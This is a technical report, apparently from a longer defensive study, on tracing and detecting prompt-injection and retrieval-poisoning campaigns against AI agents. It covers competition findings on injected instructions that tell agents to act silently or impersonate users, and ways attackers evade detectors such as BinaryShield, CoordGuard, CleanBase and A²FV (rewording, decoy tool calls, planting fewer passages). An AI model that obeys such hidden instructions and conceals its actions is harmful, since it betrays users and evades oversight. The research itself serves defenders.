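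According to SC Media, the researchers traced the payment scam to a GitHub account with ten repositories (project folders) linked to malicious sites. The sites gave agents different reasons to make small payments, such as settling a copyright dispute or downloading a market analysis. A detector that compared only these reasons might have missed the connection between the sites. The shared GitHub account exposed it, much as access keys connected the versions of AkiraBot.

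### One busy account on Moltbook

AI agents can also receive injections from each other. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026) collected 47,735 Moltbook posts and comments in February 2026 and used keywords to classify 4,209 of them as injections. One account wrote 1,137 of these, or 27%.

The published counts give an injection rate of 8.8%, which would have been 6.6% without that account's injections. One of the platform's more than 1.5 million accounts therefore raised the measured rate by a third. It also affected the apparent mix of attacks, because anything it did often would look typical of Moltbook.

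Keane reports a larger effect, with the rate falling from 18.85% to 10.07% as the collection grew to 137,014 items and the account's share of injections shrank to 3.1%. These figures are inconsistent. Based on the counts, the first rate should be 8.8%, so the rate rose slightly instead of falling. And 3.1% of the 13,799 injections in the larger collection is about 430, fewer than the 1,137 the account had already posted.

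The keyword method adds more uncertainty because it counted embedded marketing as injection and could mistake a post about a well-known attack for the attack itself. But the concentration in one account is still a useful warning. A study should report how many accounts or websites the injections came from, along with the number of injections, and how its results change without the largest source.

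### What 464 attackers had in common

On the web, researchers usually have to guess who wrote an injection. In a competition, the organisers know which account submitted each attack, so they can check whether similar attacks have the same author.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI. The 464 participants wrote text that an agent would encounter during a task, such as in an email or a code comment. The text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action, usually without revealing it in its final answer. Participants made about 272,000 attempts across 13 models and 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the results are still useful for studying how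 attackers resemble each other.

To find out which strategies participants used, the researchers had a language model describe up to eight strategies in each submission, which gave more than 150,000 descriptions. They embedded the descriptions and sorted them into nearly 1,000 groups with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of group centres. A model summarised ten descriptions from each group, and a larger model condensed the summaries into a short list. The researchers checked the list by hand and settled on 27 strategies.

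The user of k-means chooses the number of groups, and the final count of 27 depends on how broadly someone defines a strategy. The method also compared a model's descriptions of the attacks, so it could group two attacks with very different wording if the model described them the same way. That is helpful for studying techniques but not for identifying authors.

Even so, many attackers used the same techniques. If all 464 participants used at least one of the 27 strategies, each strategy had at least 17 users on average. An attempt could use several strategies. The most common, used in 51% of attempts, was to give a false justification for the harmful action. In 44% of attempts, the attacker told the agent to act silently, and in 41% the attacker impersonated the user or someone in authority.

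The rules explain some of this. Participants had to keep the attack hidden, so many asked the agent to stay silent about it. Everyone who attacked the same scenario also needed the agent to take the same action. Unrelated attackers with the same goal may therefore share even the parts of an attack that they can't change.

As on Moltbook, a few people produced most of the data, with the 50 most active participants accounting for about 88% of the activity. A strategy that looks common may therefore have been the favourite of only a few of them. The organisers removed duplicates using MD5 hashes, which catch only exact copies, so near-copies still counted as new attempts. Dziemian and colleagues say it is unclear how to correct for participants who repeat one strategy many times.

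### Near-copies with one author and with nine

The researchers also compared the text of the successful attacks directly. They linked any two whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8, then grouped all the attacks that were connected directly or through others. They kept groups that covered at least three scenarios, which left five:

| Approach | Attacks | Scenarios | Average similarity | Authors |
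|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretends the agent is in a simulation | 63 | 21 | 0.920 | 1 |
| Poses as a formal document that replaces the rules | 11 | 8 | 0.829 | 1 |
| Uses lines and emojis to present new rules | 18 | 7 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Assigns the agent a false set of values | 6 | 5 | 0.991 | 1 |
| Starts with harmless text, then adds commands | 19 | 3 | 0.845 | 9 |

Four of the five groups each came from one person, so near-copies can be good evidence of a common author. But the fifth group had nine authors, and its average similarity was higher than that of two single-author groups. A threshold of 0.84 on average similarity would keep the nine-author group and exclude those two. No threshold would separate the nine-author group from all four single-author groups.

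The results may also overstate how reliable similarity is. People attacking the same scenario had the same target and could see the same conversation, so they were especially likely to write similar text. The researchers left out groups that covered only one or two scenarios, which could have removed many groups with several authors.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have written similar attacks because they knew the same published techniques. The simulation template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. While only one person is using such a template, another copy probably comes from that person, but once someone publishes it, a copy could come from anyone who has read about it.

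### How much a shared feature reveals

A simple calculation shows why common techniques are such weak evidence. Suppose that a share p of all attacks use a technique, and that each attacker always uses the same techniques. Two attacks by one person will both use it with probability p. Two attacks by unrelated people will both use it with probability p². Finding it in both attacks therefore multiplies the odds that they have the same author by

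p / p² = 1 / p

Suppose also that 1% of the pairs a defender examines have the same author, so the odds start at 1 to 99. Using the competition's figures for three strategies and an invented one for a payment account gives these results:

| Feature found in both attacks | Share of attacks with it | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a common author |
|---|---|---|---|
| False justification | 51% | 2 | 2% |
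| Promised rewards or threats | 2.4% | 41 | 29% |
| Switching between languages | 0.6% | 175 | 64% |
| The same payment account (invented figure) | 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |

The percentages are only illustrative, because real attackers change techniques and copy each other. A defender also needs to know how common a feature is among attackers, which is hard to learn for a company that sees only its own agents. A template that seems unique in one company's logs may be on a thousand other websites.

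Someone who copies a successful injection can keep its wording but has to replace the payment account to receive any money. Two injections with the same wording but different accounts may therefore come from an author and a copier. A shared account suggests a single beneficiary, even when the wording differs. Accounts can't be compared for most of the injections found on the web so far, because these are written to make the agent output random numbers, tell stories or stay silent, and they send nothing back to anyone.

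## Matching reworded injections by meaning

Researchers could group most of the injections they found on the web by counting shared words, because hardly anyone had reworded them. If attackers start sending each agent a different paraphrase, defenders will have to compare meanings. Microsoft's BinaryShield does this for suspicious prompts, and other systems do it for passages that attackers plant in the document collections AI assistants search. These systems recognise ordinary paraphrases fairly well. They have more trouble telling attacks from harmless texts on the same subject and catching attackers who know how the comparison works.

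### How BinaryShield makes a fingerprint

Gill and colleagues built BinaryShield for services that can't share their users' prompts. When one service flags a suspicious prompt, it sends the others only a fingerprint of it, and they report back only the number of matching entries in their own logs.

The program first removes personal data, because a detector will sometimes flag a harmless prompt. It replaces names, email addresses, account numbers and similar details with labels, so "Send Maria's invoice to maria@example.com" becomes "Send [PERSON]'s invoice to [EMAIL]". Two copies of an attack then look more alike if the attacker changed only the names. But this step also removes some of the best evidence of a common author, such as the address that stolen data goes to. If two injections name the same payment account and the program recognises it as personal data, the account can no longer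 be used to link them.

Next, the program computes an embedding of the remaining text and keeps only the sign of each number, which gives one bit per number. It then adds noise, keeping each bit with probability

p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

and flipping it otherwise. The operator chooses α. At α = 0 every bit is a coin toss, so the fingerprint reveals nothing and matches nothing. At α = 2, the value in most of the tests, p is 0.88, and the program flips about 92 bits in a fingerprint of 768.

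Services compare fingerprints by Hamming distance. Each service adds noise to its own fingerprints, so two copies of the same prompt will differ. At α = 2, each bit differs with probability 2p(1 − p), or 0.21, so the copies differ in about 161 of 768 bits. Two random fingerprints differ in about 384. The threshold has to lie between these figures, and in one test the best value was 276.

The design also attaches a record of which tools the model used, but Gill and colleagues had no data to test that part.

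### From single words to full paraphrases

For the main test, GPT-4o rewrote a set of attack prompts, either replacing one to 20 words with synonyms or paraphrasing the whole prompt. The researchers paired each original with its rewritten version, added an equal number of pairs of unrelated harmless prompts, and compared BinaryShield with SimHash on the combined set.

| Change to the attack | BinaryShield F1 | SimHash F1 |
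|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 words replaced | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| 20 words replaced | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Full paraphrase | 0.94 | 0.77 |

SimHash did better on full paraphrases than one might expect, since a thorough paraphrase should share few words with the original. The test material probably helped. The attacks were jailbreaks, prompts that users type to make a chatbot break its rules. These are often far longer than an instruction hidden in a web page, and a paraphrase of a long prompt is likely to keep many of its words. The harmless pairs were also easy to reject because the two prompts in each were unrelated. Both factors would have helped BinaryShield too.

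GPT-4o's instructions were to paraphrase the prompt and keep the attack's purpose, not to evade the detector, and it received no similarity scores and no second try. An attacker trying to evade the detector can generate 50 versions, compute their embeddings and send only the ones that lie far apart.

Gill and colleagues checked that the paraphrases were still attacks using Microsoft's own detector, which flagged 78.0% of them, compared with 80.4% of the originals. That doesn't necessarily mean a model would obey the paraphrases.

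### Searching a log for a rare attack

A test with as many matching pairs as unrelated ones hides the main difficulty of searching a log, where almost everything is harmless. On full paraphrases, BinaryShield had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.95. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, it would find 950 of the true matches. If those made up 92% of its reports, it must also have made about 83 false ones, so its false-positive rate was about 8.3%:

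false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.95 × 0.08 / 0.92 ≈ 0.083

In a log with 100,000 harmless entries and ten copies of an attack, one search at the same threshold would return about 8,300 false matches and nine or ten real ones.

This calculation is only illustrative, because the test measured how often two unrelated harmless prompts matched, whereas a search compares an attack with everything in the log. Some entries will be much closer to the attack, such as a security team's questions about it, while others may be further away. A defender can reduce false matches by setting a stricter threshold, but would then miss more copies. Adding less noise also helps. At α = 3, BinaryShield made 36 false matches in the whole test, a rate of about 4%, but that rate would still produce around 4,000 false matches per search.

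Gill and colleagues also ran searches in large logs, but measured how high the right entry ranked. They hid the attacks among real chatbot conversations and searched for a reworded copy of each one. With 100,000 entries and α = 2, BinaryShield ranked the right entry first in 79.2% of searches and in the top five in 92.9%. Full embeddings, with no noise and nothing discarded, reached 85.3% and 96.5%. Log size made little difference, since BinaryShield's first-place rate was 81.1% with 10,000 entries. On a second collection of jailbreaks, that rate was 93.8% with 100,000 entries.

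These results are more encouraging than the 8.3% figure. In about four searches out of five, the right entry was closer than anything else in the log, so some threshold would have returned only that entry. But the defender has to choose the threshold without knowing where the right entry is, and the best value may be different for the next attack. The researchers also made sure that every attack had a copy to find, and a ranking puts some entry first even when the log contains no attack.

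An analyst inside each service could read the top five results for every fingerprint that arrives. That is manageable if fingerprints are rare, and it may be the best way to use the system. The analyst would need a longer list for a campaign with 50 copies in one log, and the approach becomes impractical if the first detector flags thousands of prompts a day.

Computing time is not the obstacle. BinaryShield took 0.38 seconds to run 968 searches of the largest log, 38 times faster than full embeddings.

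### What the noise protects

Companies can't safely share the embeddings themselves, because software can often reconstruct the text from them. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones from the embeddings of one OpenAI model, counting only exact matches but ignoring capitalization and stray spaces. All the texts were 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a one-sentence injection.

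Longer texts are harder to recover from their embeddings. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reports exact recovery of 94% of passages cut to 32 tokens from one model's embeddings, but only 8% of passages of about 81 tokens from another's. The method in both studies must be trained separately for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need this training. Its reconstructions are less exact, but it still recovered sensitive information from Enron's emails at a rate above 80%.

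BinaryShield discards much of the detail that these methods rely on, and adding noise to ordinary embeddings made reconstruction much harder in the 2025 study. Gill and colleagues didn't try to reconstruct prompts from BinaryShield's fingerprints, so whether anyone could is unknown.

Confirming a guess is much easier than reconstructing a prompt. Anyone with the same software can fingerprint a suspected prompt and check whether the result is close to the shared fingerprint. BinaryShield is built to make this comparison, and in the log test it usually picked the right candidate out of 100,000 when given only a paraphrase. A curious employee at another service could therefore test a list of medical questions and learn that somebody had asked one of them, though not who. DCC's manual warned of a similar risk with its checksums.

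The formal privacy guarantee doesn't prevent this, because α limits what each bit reveals, and a fingerprint has hundreds of bits. At α = 2, seeing one bit can change the odds between two possible prompts by a factor of up to e², or about 7.4. If the two prompts' fingerprints differ in 100 places before noise is added, the limit rises to about 7.4¹⁰⁰, which is too high to offer any protection in practice. The operator would need an α of about 0.003 to keep the limit at 7.4 for a whole 768-bit fingerprint.

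Matching stops working long before that. These are the results for a log of 50,000 entries:

| α | Share of bits kept | Right entry first | Right entry in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 68% | 14% | 26% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 44% | 65% |
| 1.25 | 78% | 62% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 73% | 90% |
| Full embeddings | – | 86% | 97% |

At α = 0.1, the correct entry never ranked first. No setting can both find reworded copies and stop a recipient from checking guesses, because the two tasks are the same. Users' main protections are the removal of personal data, the small number of prompts a service shares, and rules about who may query the fingerprints. BinaryShield may still be a good choice inside one company, where the alternative is often to share nothing.

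### Passages planted together

CoordGuard deals with a slightly different attack. Many assistants answer questions by searching a document collection and giving the model the few passages that match best. An attacker who can add documents to the collection may plant several passages that support the same false answer in different words. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, describe how CoordGuard looks for such a group among the passages retrieved for one question, typically five. (They released the paper in October 2026, ahead of a 2027 conference.)

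The planted passages in this attack have to be alike. Each one has to resemble the question, or the search won't retrieve it. They also have to resemble each other, because they all make the same claim about the same thing, and their agreement can lead a model to accept the claim or let them outvote the accurate passages.

CoordGuard computes an embedding for the question and for each passage. For every pair of passages, it multiplies their similarity to each other by the lower of their two similarities to the question. If two passages have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and of 0.9 and 0.8 to the question, the pair scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Two passages that closely resemble each other but have little to do with the question get a low score.

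The program then measures how unusual each pair is for that question. It subtracts the median pair score and divides by the median distance from that median, and it links pairs for which the result is above 1. With a median of 0.49 and a typical distance of 0.06, for example, it would link every pair that scores above 0.55. Finally, it rates each group of linked passages:

group score = average similarity within the group × average similarity to the question × ln(1 + number of passages)

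Three passages with averages of 0.9 and 0.85 would score about 1.06. CoordGuard can always remove the highest-scoring group, or remove it only when its score is unusually high compared with scores for harmless questions.

Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, with three planted passages for each. At least one planted passage reached the model for 94% of the questions, and all three did for 53%. Attack success below is the share of affected questions on which the model gave the attacker's answer.

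| Defence | Attack success | Correct answers when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| Remove the top group every time | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| Remove it only if the score is unusually high | 32.5% | 30.8% |

Removing the top group every time cut attacks by more than two-thirds, but the assistant also gave about two-fifths fewer correct answers. Because CoordGuard compares each pair with the others for the same question, it finds a group for almost every question, including 90% of harmless ones.

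The group score doesn't distinguish attacked questions from harmless ones very well. Across seven embedding models, the AUC ranged from 0.657 to 0.740, so an attacked question outscored a harmless one only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. The threshold in the last row of the table flagged 51% of attacked questions and 10% of harmless ones. If 100 questions out of 100,000 were under attack, it would flag about 51 of them along with almost 10,000 harmless ones.

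False alarms do limited harm here because CoordGuard only removes some passages, and the model can often answer from the rest. That is why correct answers fell by just two percentage points at that threshold. The alarms would do much more harm if a security team treated all 10,000 as evidence of a coordinated attack.

### Harmless passages on the same subject

Legitimate passages about one person or event also resemble the question and each other. In 80% of the cases where CoordGuard's filtering made the assistant worse on harmless questions, the group it removed contained the only passages with the answer. Near-duplicates accounted for 1% of these cases, so removing duplicates first would barely help.

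*GuardRAG* (2026) gives an extreme example from another detector that groups passages by meaning. Of ten passages retrieved for a question, five supported a false answer (Montgomery County), four supported the right answer (Lehigh County), and one was irrelevant. The detector put the nine that supported either answer in one group and removed them all, leaving the model with only the irrelevant passage.

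*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) measured how often this kind of confusion happens. Lee and Kim had a language model write groups of six passages that supported a false answer in different words. They tested several rules on these groups and on pairs of legitimate passages about the same subject.

| Rule | Reworded groups detected | Legitimate pairs wrongly flagged |
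|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 0% | Not reported |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The complete failure of word overlap is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because Lee and Kim had already discarded groups whose passages overlapped by more than 0.60. The embedding results are more useful. At a threshold of 0.95, the 1.8% false-match rate would still produce many false matches in a large log, and the stricter threshold that would fix this misses nearly all the attacks.

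Besides helping attackers avoid detection, rewording their passages can make an attack more effective. When the model was given six identical copies alongside accurate passages, it gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time. With six reworded passages, it did so 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they looked like independent sources.

Scanning a whole collection in advance makes the rare-attack problem easy to see. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links each document to the ten most similar ones, keeps only the links that are much stronger than average, and flags any set of three or more documents that all link to each other. Requiring every pair in a set to be linked prevents chains of links from grouping dissimilar documents.

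CleanBase wrongly flagged only 1.8% of the harmless documents in a collection of 2.68 million, but that is about 48,000 documents, and the researchers had planted just 500 malicious ones. In one of the harder tests, it found about nine-tenths of the planted documents, yet fewer than one in 100 of the documents it flagged was malicious. Deleting all the flagged documents barely affected the assistant's answers, since other documents contained the same information, but they would be nearly useless as a list of suspects.

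### Attackers who know the detector

Li and colleagues tried several ways of evading CoordGuard when it removed the top group every time. Simple paraphrasing made the groups easier to detect. Passages that a model wrote to be less alike succeeded 29.0% of the time, compared with 55.0% without a defence. In another test, the attacker wrote several candidate passages and chose those with low group scores, which raised the success rate only from 18.0% to 21.9%. Choosing candidates that also fooled the model raised it to about 23%.

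Choosing low-scoring passages worked better against a version of the filter that acted only on very high scores. It reduced the share of attacks that triggered the filter from 33% to 13%, and half of the attacks then succeeded. Nobody has tested an attacker who optimises the passages against the complete system.

There is a simpler way around CoordGuard, which is to plant fewer passages. Li and colleagues kept the question and the accurate passages the same and varied how many planted ones the model saw:

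| Planted passages | Success with no defence | Success when CoordGuard always removes the top group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 8.1% |

A single passage accounted for most of the attack's success, and the second and third together added less than ten percentage points. Against CoordGuard, an attacker would do better with one passage than with three, because a single passage cannot form a group. Defences that follow the majority of sources are instead more vulnerable to several passages. Attacks on them succeeded 23% of the time when one planted passage reached the model and 59% when three did.

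CleanBase similarly misses attacks that plant only two documents, because it needs three to form a set. On a collection of financial questions, reducing the number of planted documents from five to two lowered the attack's success rate from 42% to 29%, and CleanBase then had no effect. Whether an attacker would accept the lower success rate depends on how easily they could target more questions instead.

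Jin and colleagues also tested deliberate rewording, a test BinaryShield lacks. They asked GPT-4o-mini to make the planted documents as different from each other as possible while keeping their meaning. Averaged over six collections, CleanBase then missed 20% of the planted documents, up from 6%. In the collection of 2.68 million documents, it missed 41%, up from 10%, and the attack succeeded 52% of the time despite CleanBase. Without any defence, the rewording lowered the attack's success rate only from 95% to 87%.

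An attacker with full knowledge of the embedding models hid the planted documents even better, using software to keep each one close to the question but far from the others. CleanBase missed 96% of them. These adjustments also weakened the attack, with the largest drop in its success rate being from 90% to 60% before any defence. The attacker must also know which embedding model the defender uses, which is a good reason to keep that secret.

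### When the copies never meet

All of these attacks on document collections need the planted passages to be retrieved together, in answer to one question, and to support one claim. A campaign against separate agents doesn't have this constraint, because each injected instruction works on its own. An attacker can put one copy in a recipe and another in a tax guide, and each agent needs to read only one of them.

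An embedding summarises a whole text, so the embedding of a long recipe with one hidden sentence mostly reflects the recipe. Two pages with the same injection may therefore have very different embeddings, and two harmless recipes will have similar ones. BinaryShield avoids this problem when the attack makes up the whole prompt, as in its tests. For indirect injections, the defender would first have to find the suspicious sentence and compute the fingerprint from that alone.

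Isolating the sentence brings back the problem with short texts, where one word can greatly change the embedding. The attacker can also give each copy a different pretext, such as a billing error in one and a software update in another. The copies then share only the requested action, which the embedding mixes with the pretext, the tone and the rest of the sentence.

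## Linking agent sessions by tool use and writing style

An attacker who gives every injection a different pretext still needs the agents to act, which they do by calling tools. If two agents each fail to open a file, list the folder, try again and send the file out, their sessions look alike even when the injected texts have nothing in common. Park and colleagues built A²FV, which compares sessions by their tool calls, their timing and the writing style of their prompts, much as BotMiner compared machines by their traffic. In a synthetic test, it gave a pair of sessions from one campaign a higher score than an unrelated pair 82% of the time. But much of that success came from recognising the type of attack, and unrelated attackers can use the same type.

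### What the gateway records

The system runs on a gateway that handles traffic for all of a company's agents. For each session, the gateway records the prompt and when it arrived. For each tool call, it records the tool's name, the time, how much data the call involved and whether it succeeded. It has no access to the model's internal state.

The agents belong to different teams, share no memory and exchange no messages. Attacks may arrive hours apart, with other people's ordinary work in between. Because no chain of events connects the attacked sessions, the system can link them only by their similarity.

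### Three sets of features and one score

For tool use, the program combines each call with its outcome, so a failed "read file" and a successful one count as different items. It counts single calls, ordered pairs and triples of calls, what the agent tried after each failure, and which broad attack tactics the tools could serve. Security researchers have used short sequences in this way since the 1990s. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018) describes early work in which Forrest and Longstaff learned which short sequences of system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) were normal on a computer, then looked for rare ones.

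The timing features include the number of calls, the length of the session, the gaps between calls and the amounts of data. To measure style, the program counts sequences of three to five characters in the prompt and of three to five bytes in its encoded form, giving more weight to rarer sequences. These sequences reflect punctuation, spelling and favourite phrases more than meaning.

The program calculates a cosine similarity for each set of features and adds them up:

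score = 0.6 × tool use + 0 × timing + 0.4 × style

Park and colleagues chose the weights by trying every combination in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one whose groups best matched the known campaigns. The best weight for timing was zero, so timing does not affect the final score.

Here are three invented sessions. All calls succeeded unless marked otherwise.

| Session | Tool calls in order |
|---|---|
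| 1 | read file (failed), list folder, read file, send email |
| 2 | read file (failed), list folder, read file, upload file |
| 3 | open calendar, read file, send email, close ticket |

If we count only single calls, pairs and triples, each session has nine items. Sessions 1 and 2 share six of them (three calls, two pairs and a triple), so their tool-use similarity is 6/9, or 0.67. Sessions 1 and 3 share two calls and a pair, which gives 3/9, or 0.33. Suppose the style similarities are 0.5 and 0.2. Sessions 1 and 2 then score 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60, while sessions 1 and 3 score 0.28. If the attacker rewords the prompt in session 2 and its style similarity to session 1 falls to 0.1, sessions 1 and 2 score 0.44, which is still higher than sessions 1 and 3.

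The style features come from the session's prompt, which makes sense when the attacker types directly into an agent's public chat window. If the attacker hides the instruction in a web page, the prompt was written by an innocent user, and the injected sentence contains little style to measure.

### A benchmark with invented attackers

No public dataset contained campaigns of this kind, so the researchers generated one with 2,000 sessions. Harmless tasks adapted from existing agent benchmarks made up 70% of the sessions, and isolated attacks made up another 15%. The last 15% was 24 campaigns averaging 12.5 sessions each. GPT-5.5 generated most of the sessions.

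Each attacker was a "persona", a set of instructions that fixed the kind of payload (what the attack tries to do), the writing style, the timing and the preferred tools. This makes the attackers easier for the system to tell apart, because the personas differ by design in the features it compares. A real attacker may have no consistent preference for particular tools, or may let the agent choose them.

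| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Tool use and style, weighted 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.82 |
| Tool use alone | 0.78 |
| Style alone | 0.71 |
| Timing alone | 0.56 |
| Single-session detectors, adapted to compare sessions | 0.51–0.52 |
| Language models asked to group the sessions | 0.50–0.51 |

Equal weights for tool use and style gave an AUC of 0.825, so choosing the weights carefully made no real difference. Adding timing with an equal weight lowered the AUC to 0.73.

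The last two rows are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers adapted the single-session detectors by treating two sessions as similar if their attack scores were close. Two obvious attacks by unrelated attackers would both score near the maximum and count as a match, so this method had little chance of working.

The language models had a different handicap because they received the sessions in 40 batches of 50. If the batches were random, any two of the 2,000 sessions had only a 2.5% chance of landing in the same one. Even a perfect judge could then link only 2.5% of the true pairs and would have to guess on the rest, for an AUC of 0.025 + 0.975/2, or about 0.51. The best model scored 0.506. The test is therefore almost no evidence of how well a model could link sessions it read together, and Park and colleagues accept that a model may do better than their system when all the sessions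 fit in one context.

### What the score was recognising

The attackers fell into four families by payload. When the researchers compared only pairs within the same family, the AUC fell from 0.818 to 0.599, losing more than two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. They take the remaining 0.099 above chance as evidence that the payload doesn't explain everything. That is fair, but security teams most need help with these same-family pairs, because they can already see that stealing a login key and changing a payment are different attacks.

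To separate style from identity, the researchers also generated 120 new sessions in which each attacker wrote in two styles and several attackers shared each style. They checked whether the system scored two sessions by the same attacker in different styles higher than two sessions by different attackers in the same style.

| Features | AUC, sessions generated by Qwen | AUC, sessions generated by Gemini |
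|---|---|---|
| Style alone | 0.271 | 0.197 |
| Tool use alone | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| Both, weighted 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.599 | 0.572 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that style was misleading, because sessions by different attackers usually looked more alike than sessions by the same attacker. A campaign that has a language model rewrite each copy in a different voice would have the same effect, and a defender would do better to ignore style. Tool use was more reliable, but not for every attacker. Its AUC ranged from 0.454 to 0.873 across the 12 attackers in the Qwen test.

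The results differed for sessions run on real agent software. The AUC was 0.704 for 48 sessions on the OpenClaw framework and 0.663 for 120 on the LangGraph framework. On LangGraph, style alone reached 0.774 and tool use alone only 0.564, whereas tool use had scored higher than style in the main benchmark. A company would therefore need to test the weights on its own agents, using campaigns whose members it had identified in some other way.

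Privacy rules could also remove some of the evidence. Deleting prompts from the logs lowered the AUC only slightly in the main benchmark, from 0.818 to 0.784, but lowered it more on LangGraph (from 0.664 to 0.564) and OpenClaw (from 0.704 to 0.581).

### Fixed disguises and decoy calls

Every attacker who ran a campaign used three levels of disguise, starting with none. At the second level, the attacker reworded the prompts, added random delays or shuffled the tool calls, and at the third did all three. The AUC barely changed, from 0.816 at the first two levels to 0.807 at the third.

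However, the groups got worse, with their V-measure falling from 0.295 to 0.261 to 0.237. V-measure runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if each group contains a single campaign and each campaign stays in a single group. So even without a disguise, an analyst could not expect a group to contain one complete campaign.

In a separate test with 800 sessions, the attackers knew the three sets of features but had no access to the scores. The AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.833. An earlier internal run, reported in the appendix, used stronger rewording and decoy tool calls, which lowered the AUC to 0.680. Park and colleagues put the smaller drop in the main results because others can reproduce it with the released files. But 0.680 matters more to a defender, since an attacker can use the stronger disguise.

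The worked example shows why decoys are effective. Suppose the injection in session 2 also makes the agent call a harmless tool between consecutive steps, using a different tool each time. The session now has seven calls, six pairs and five triples, or 18 items, and shares only three single calls with session 1. Their tool-use similarity falls from 0.67 to 3/√(9 × 18), or 0.24, below the 0.33 between session 1 and the unrelated session 3. Intrusion-detection researchers call this a mimicry attack, which *NLP Methods in Host-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) describes as mixing a malicious program's system calls with harmless ones.

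Nobody has tested A²FV against attackers who can see its scores and revise each session until the score is low enough. Cutwail's customers did something similar with SpamAssassin in 2010, so the results above are better read as an upper limit on how well A²FV would do against a careful opponent.

### Two correct pairs in the top twenty

The test that gave the AUC of 0.82 also left out harmless sessions, because its unrelated pairs were attacks from different campaigns. The appendix includes all 2,000 sessions, which form 1,999,000 pairs. Only 1,728 of these pairs, about one in 1,157, come from the same campaign.

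Two of the 20 highest-scoring pairs were correct, and five of the top 100 were. That is nearly 60 times better than picking pairs at random, but an analyst who checked all 100 would have found 95 false matches and 0.3% of the true pairs.

Park and colleagues therefore recommend filtering the sessions first with an ordinary detector. If the detector kept only the 600 attacks, there would be 179,700 pairs, and about one in 104 would be correct. But a filter discards sessions that look safe on their own, and the system was supposed to connect those too.

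Harmless sessions make the grouping less accurate because people who do the same job work in similar ways. If a helpdesk team always checks the same log before resetting a password, its sessions resemble each other and the system groups them. The V-measure was 0.440 for the campaigns alone and 0.269 with harmless sessions included. Blocking a group automatically could stop a whole team's work. SynchroTrap could act on its groups because it discarded the small ones, but these campaigns would all fall below its size cut-off.

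For these reasons, the researchers want the system to rank sessions for analysts and never to block anything itself. It would compare only sessions from a limited period, since doubling the number of sessions quadruples the number of pairs. For each suspected campaign, the analyst would see a few typical sessions and how much tool use and writing style each contributed to the score. A language model could examine groups with low scores more closely. The researchers also recommend deleting harmless sessions' fingerprints early, because a record of writing style can identify an employee.

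### The habits of models

Tool calls are also indirect evidence about an attacker, because the hijacked agent makes them. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, then trained a classifier to identify the model from its clicks, scrolling, typing and timing. The F1 score was above 0.70 for most models and 0.96 for the easiest one to identify. Random delays between actions made the classifier less accurate until the researchers retrained it on sessions with delays.

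The classifier did little better than guessing when the same models ran in a different harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Two sessions may therefore look alike because the same model was running in the same harness, even if different people attacked them. A defender could reduce this problem by comparing each session with the same agent's normal work and using only the differences. Somewhat reassuringly, the AUC on the benchmark was still 0.745 among 310 coding sessions that all came from one model, although the researchers had chosen new weights for that group.

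Writing style has the same weakness if attackers use models to write. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) studied attacks by AI agents. They built decoy services that release fake login keys only after the agent writes something, such as a note explaining a planned change. Their classifier used sequences of two to five characters, almost the same features as A²FV's style measure. From the writing alone, it picked the right model out of 15 in 45% of attacks on one service and 54% on another. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

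Many agents also named their model when the service required it, which raised the success rate to between 90% and 92%. In a further test, when the researchers told six models to give a false name, identification by name fell from 95% to 8%, while identification by writing fell only from 81% to 77%.

Pasquini and colleagues state that this identifies the model used in an attack, not the attacker using it. If a fifth of all attackers use one model, then finding its style in two attacks multiplies the odds that the same attacker is behind both by only five, by the same calculation as for shared techniques. A defender who mistook the model's style for the attacker's would group all attackers using that model into one campaign.

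### Attacks split across sessions

Azarafrooz's benchmark from April 2026 sets a different task. The detector receives all the sessions in a scenario and has to decide whether they add up to an attack. In one attack, separate sessions ask the agent to read a configuration file, summarise it, encode the summary and send it to an outside address. The detector doesn't have to work out which sessions share an attacker, because each attack scenario contains only one attack, mixed with harmless work. A²FV would probably help little here, since reading, summarising and sending are different actions and the sessions need not resemble each other.

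Besides the two detectors described at the start of this report, Azarafrooz tested one that gave the language model only a selection of messages. This detector measured how far each message's embedding lay from examples of permitted requests. It kept up to 50 entries and merged similar ones once it reached that limit.

| What the language model read | Attacks found | Found after rewriting | False alarms on harmless work that resembled an attack |
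|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
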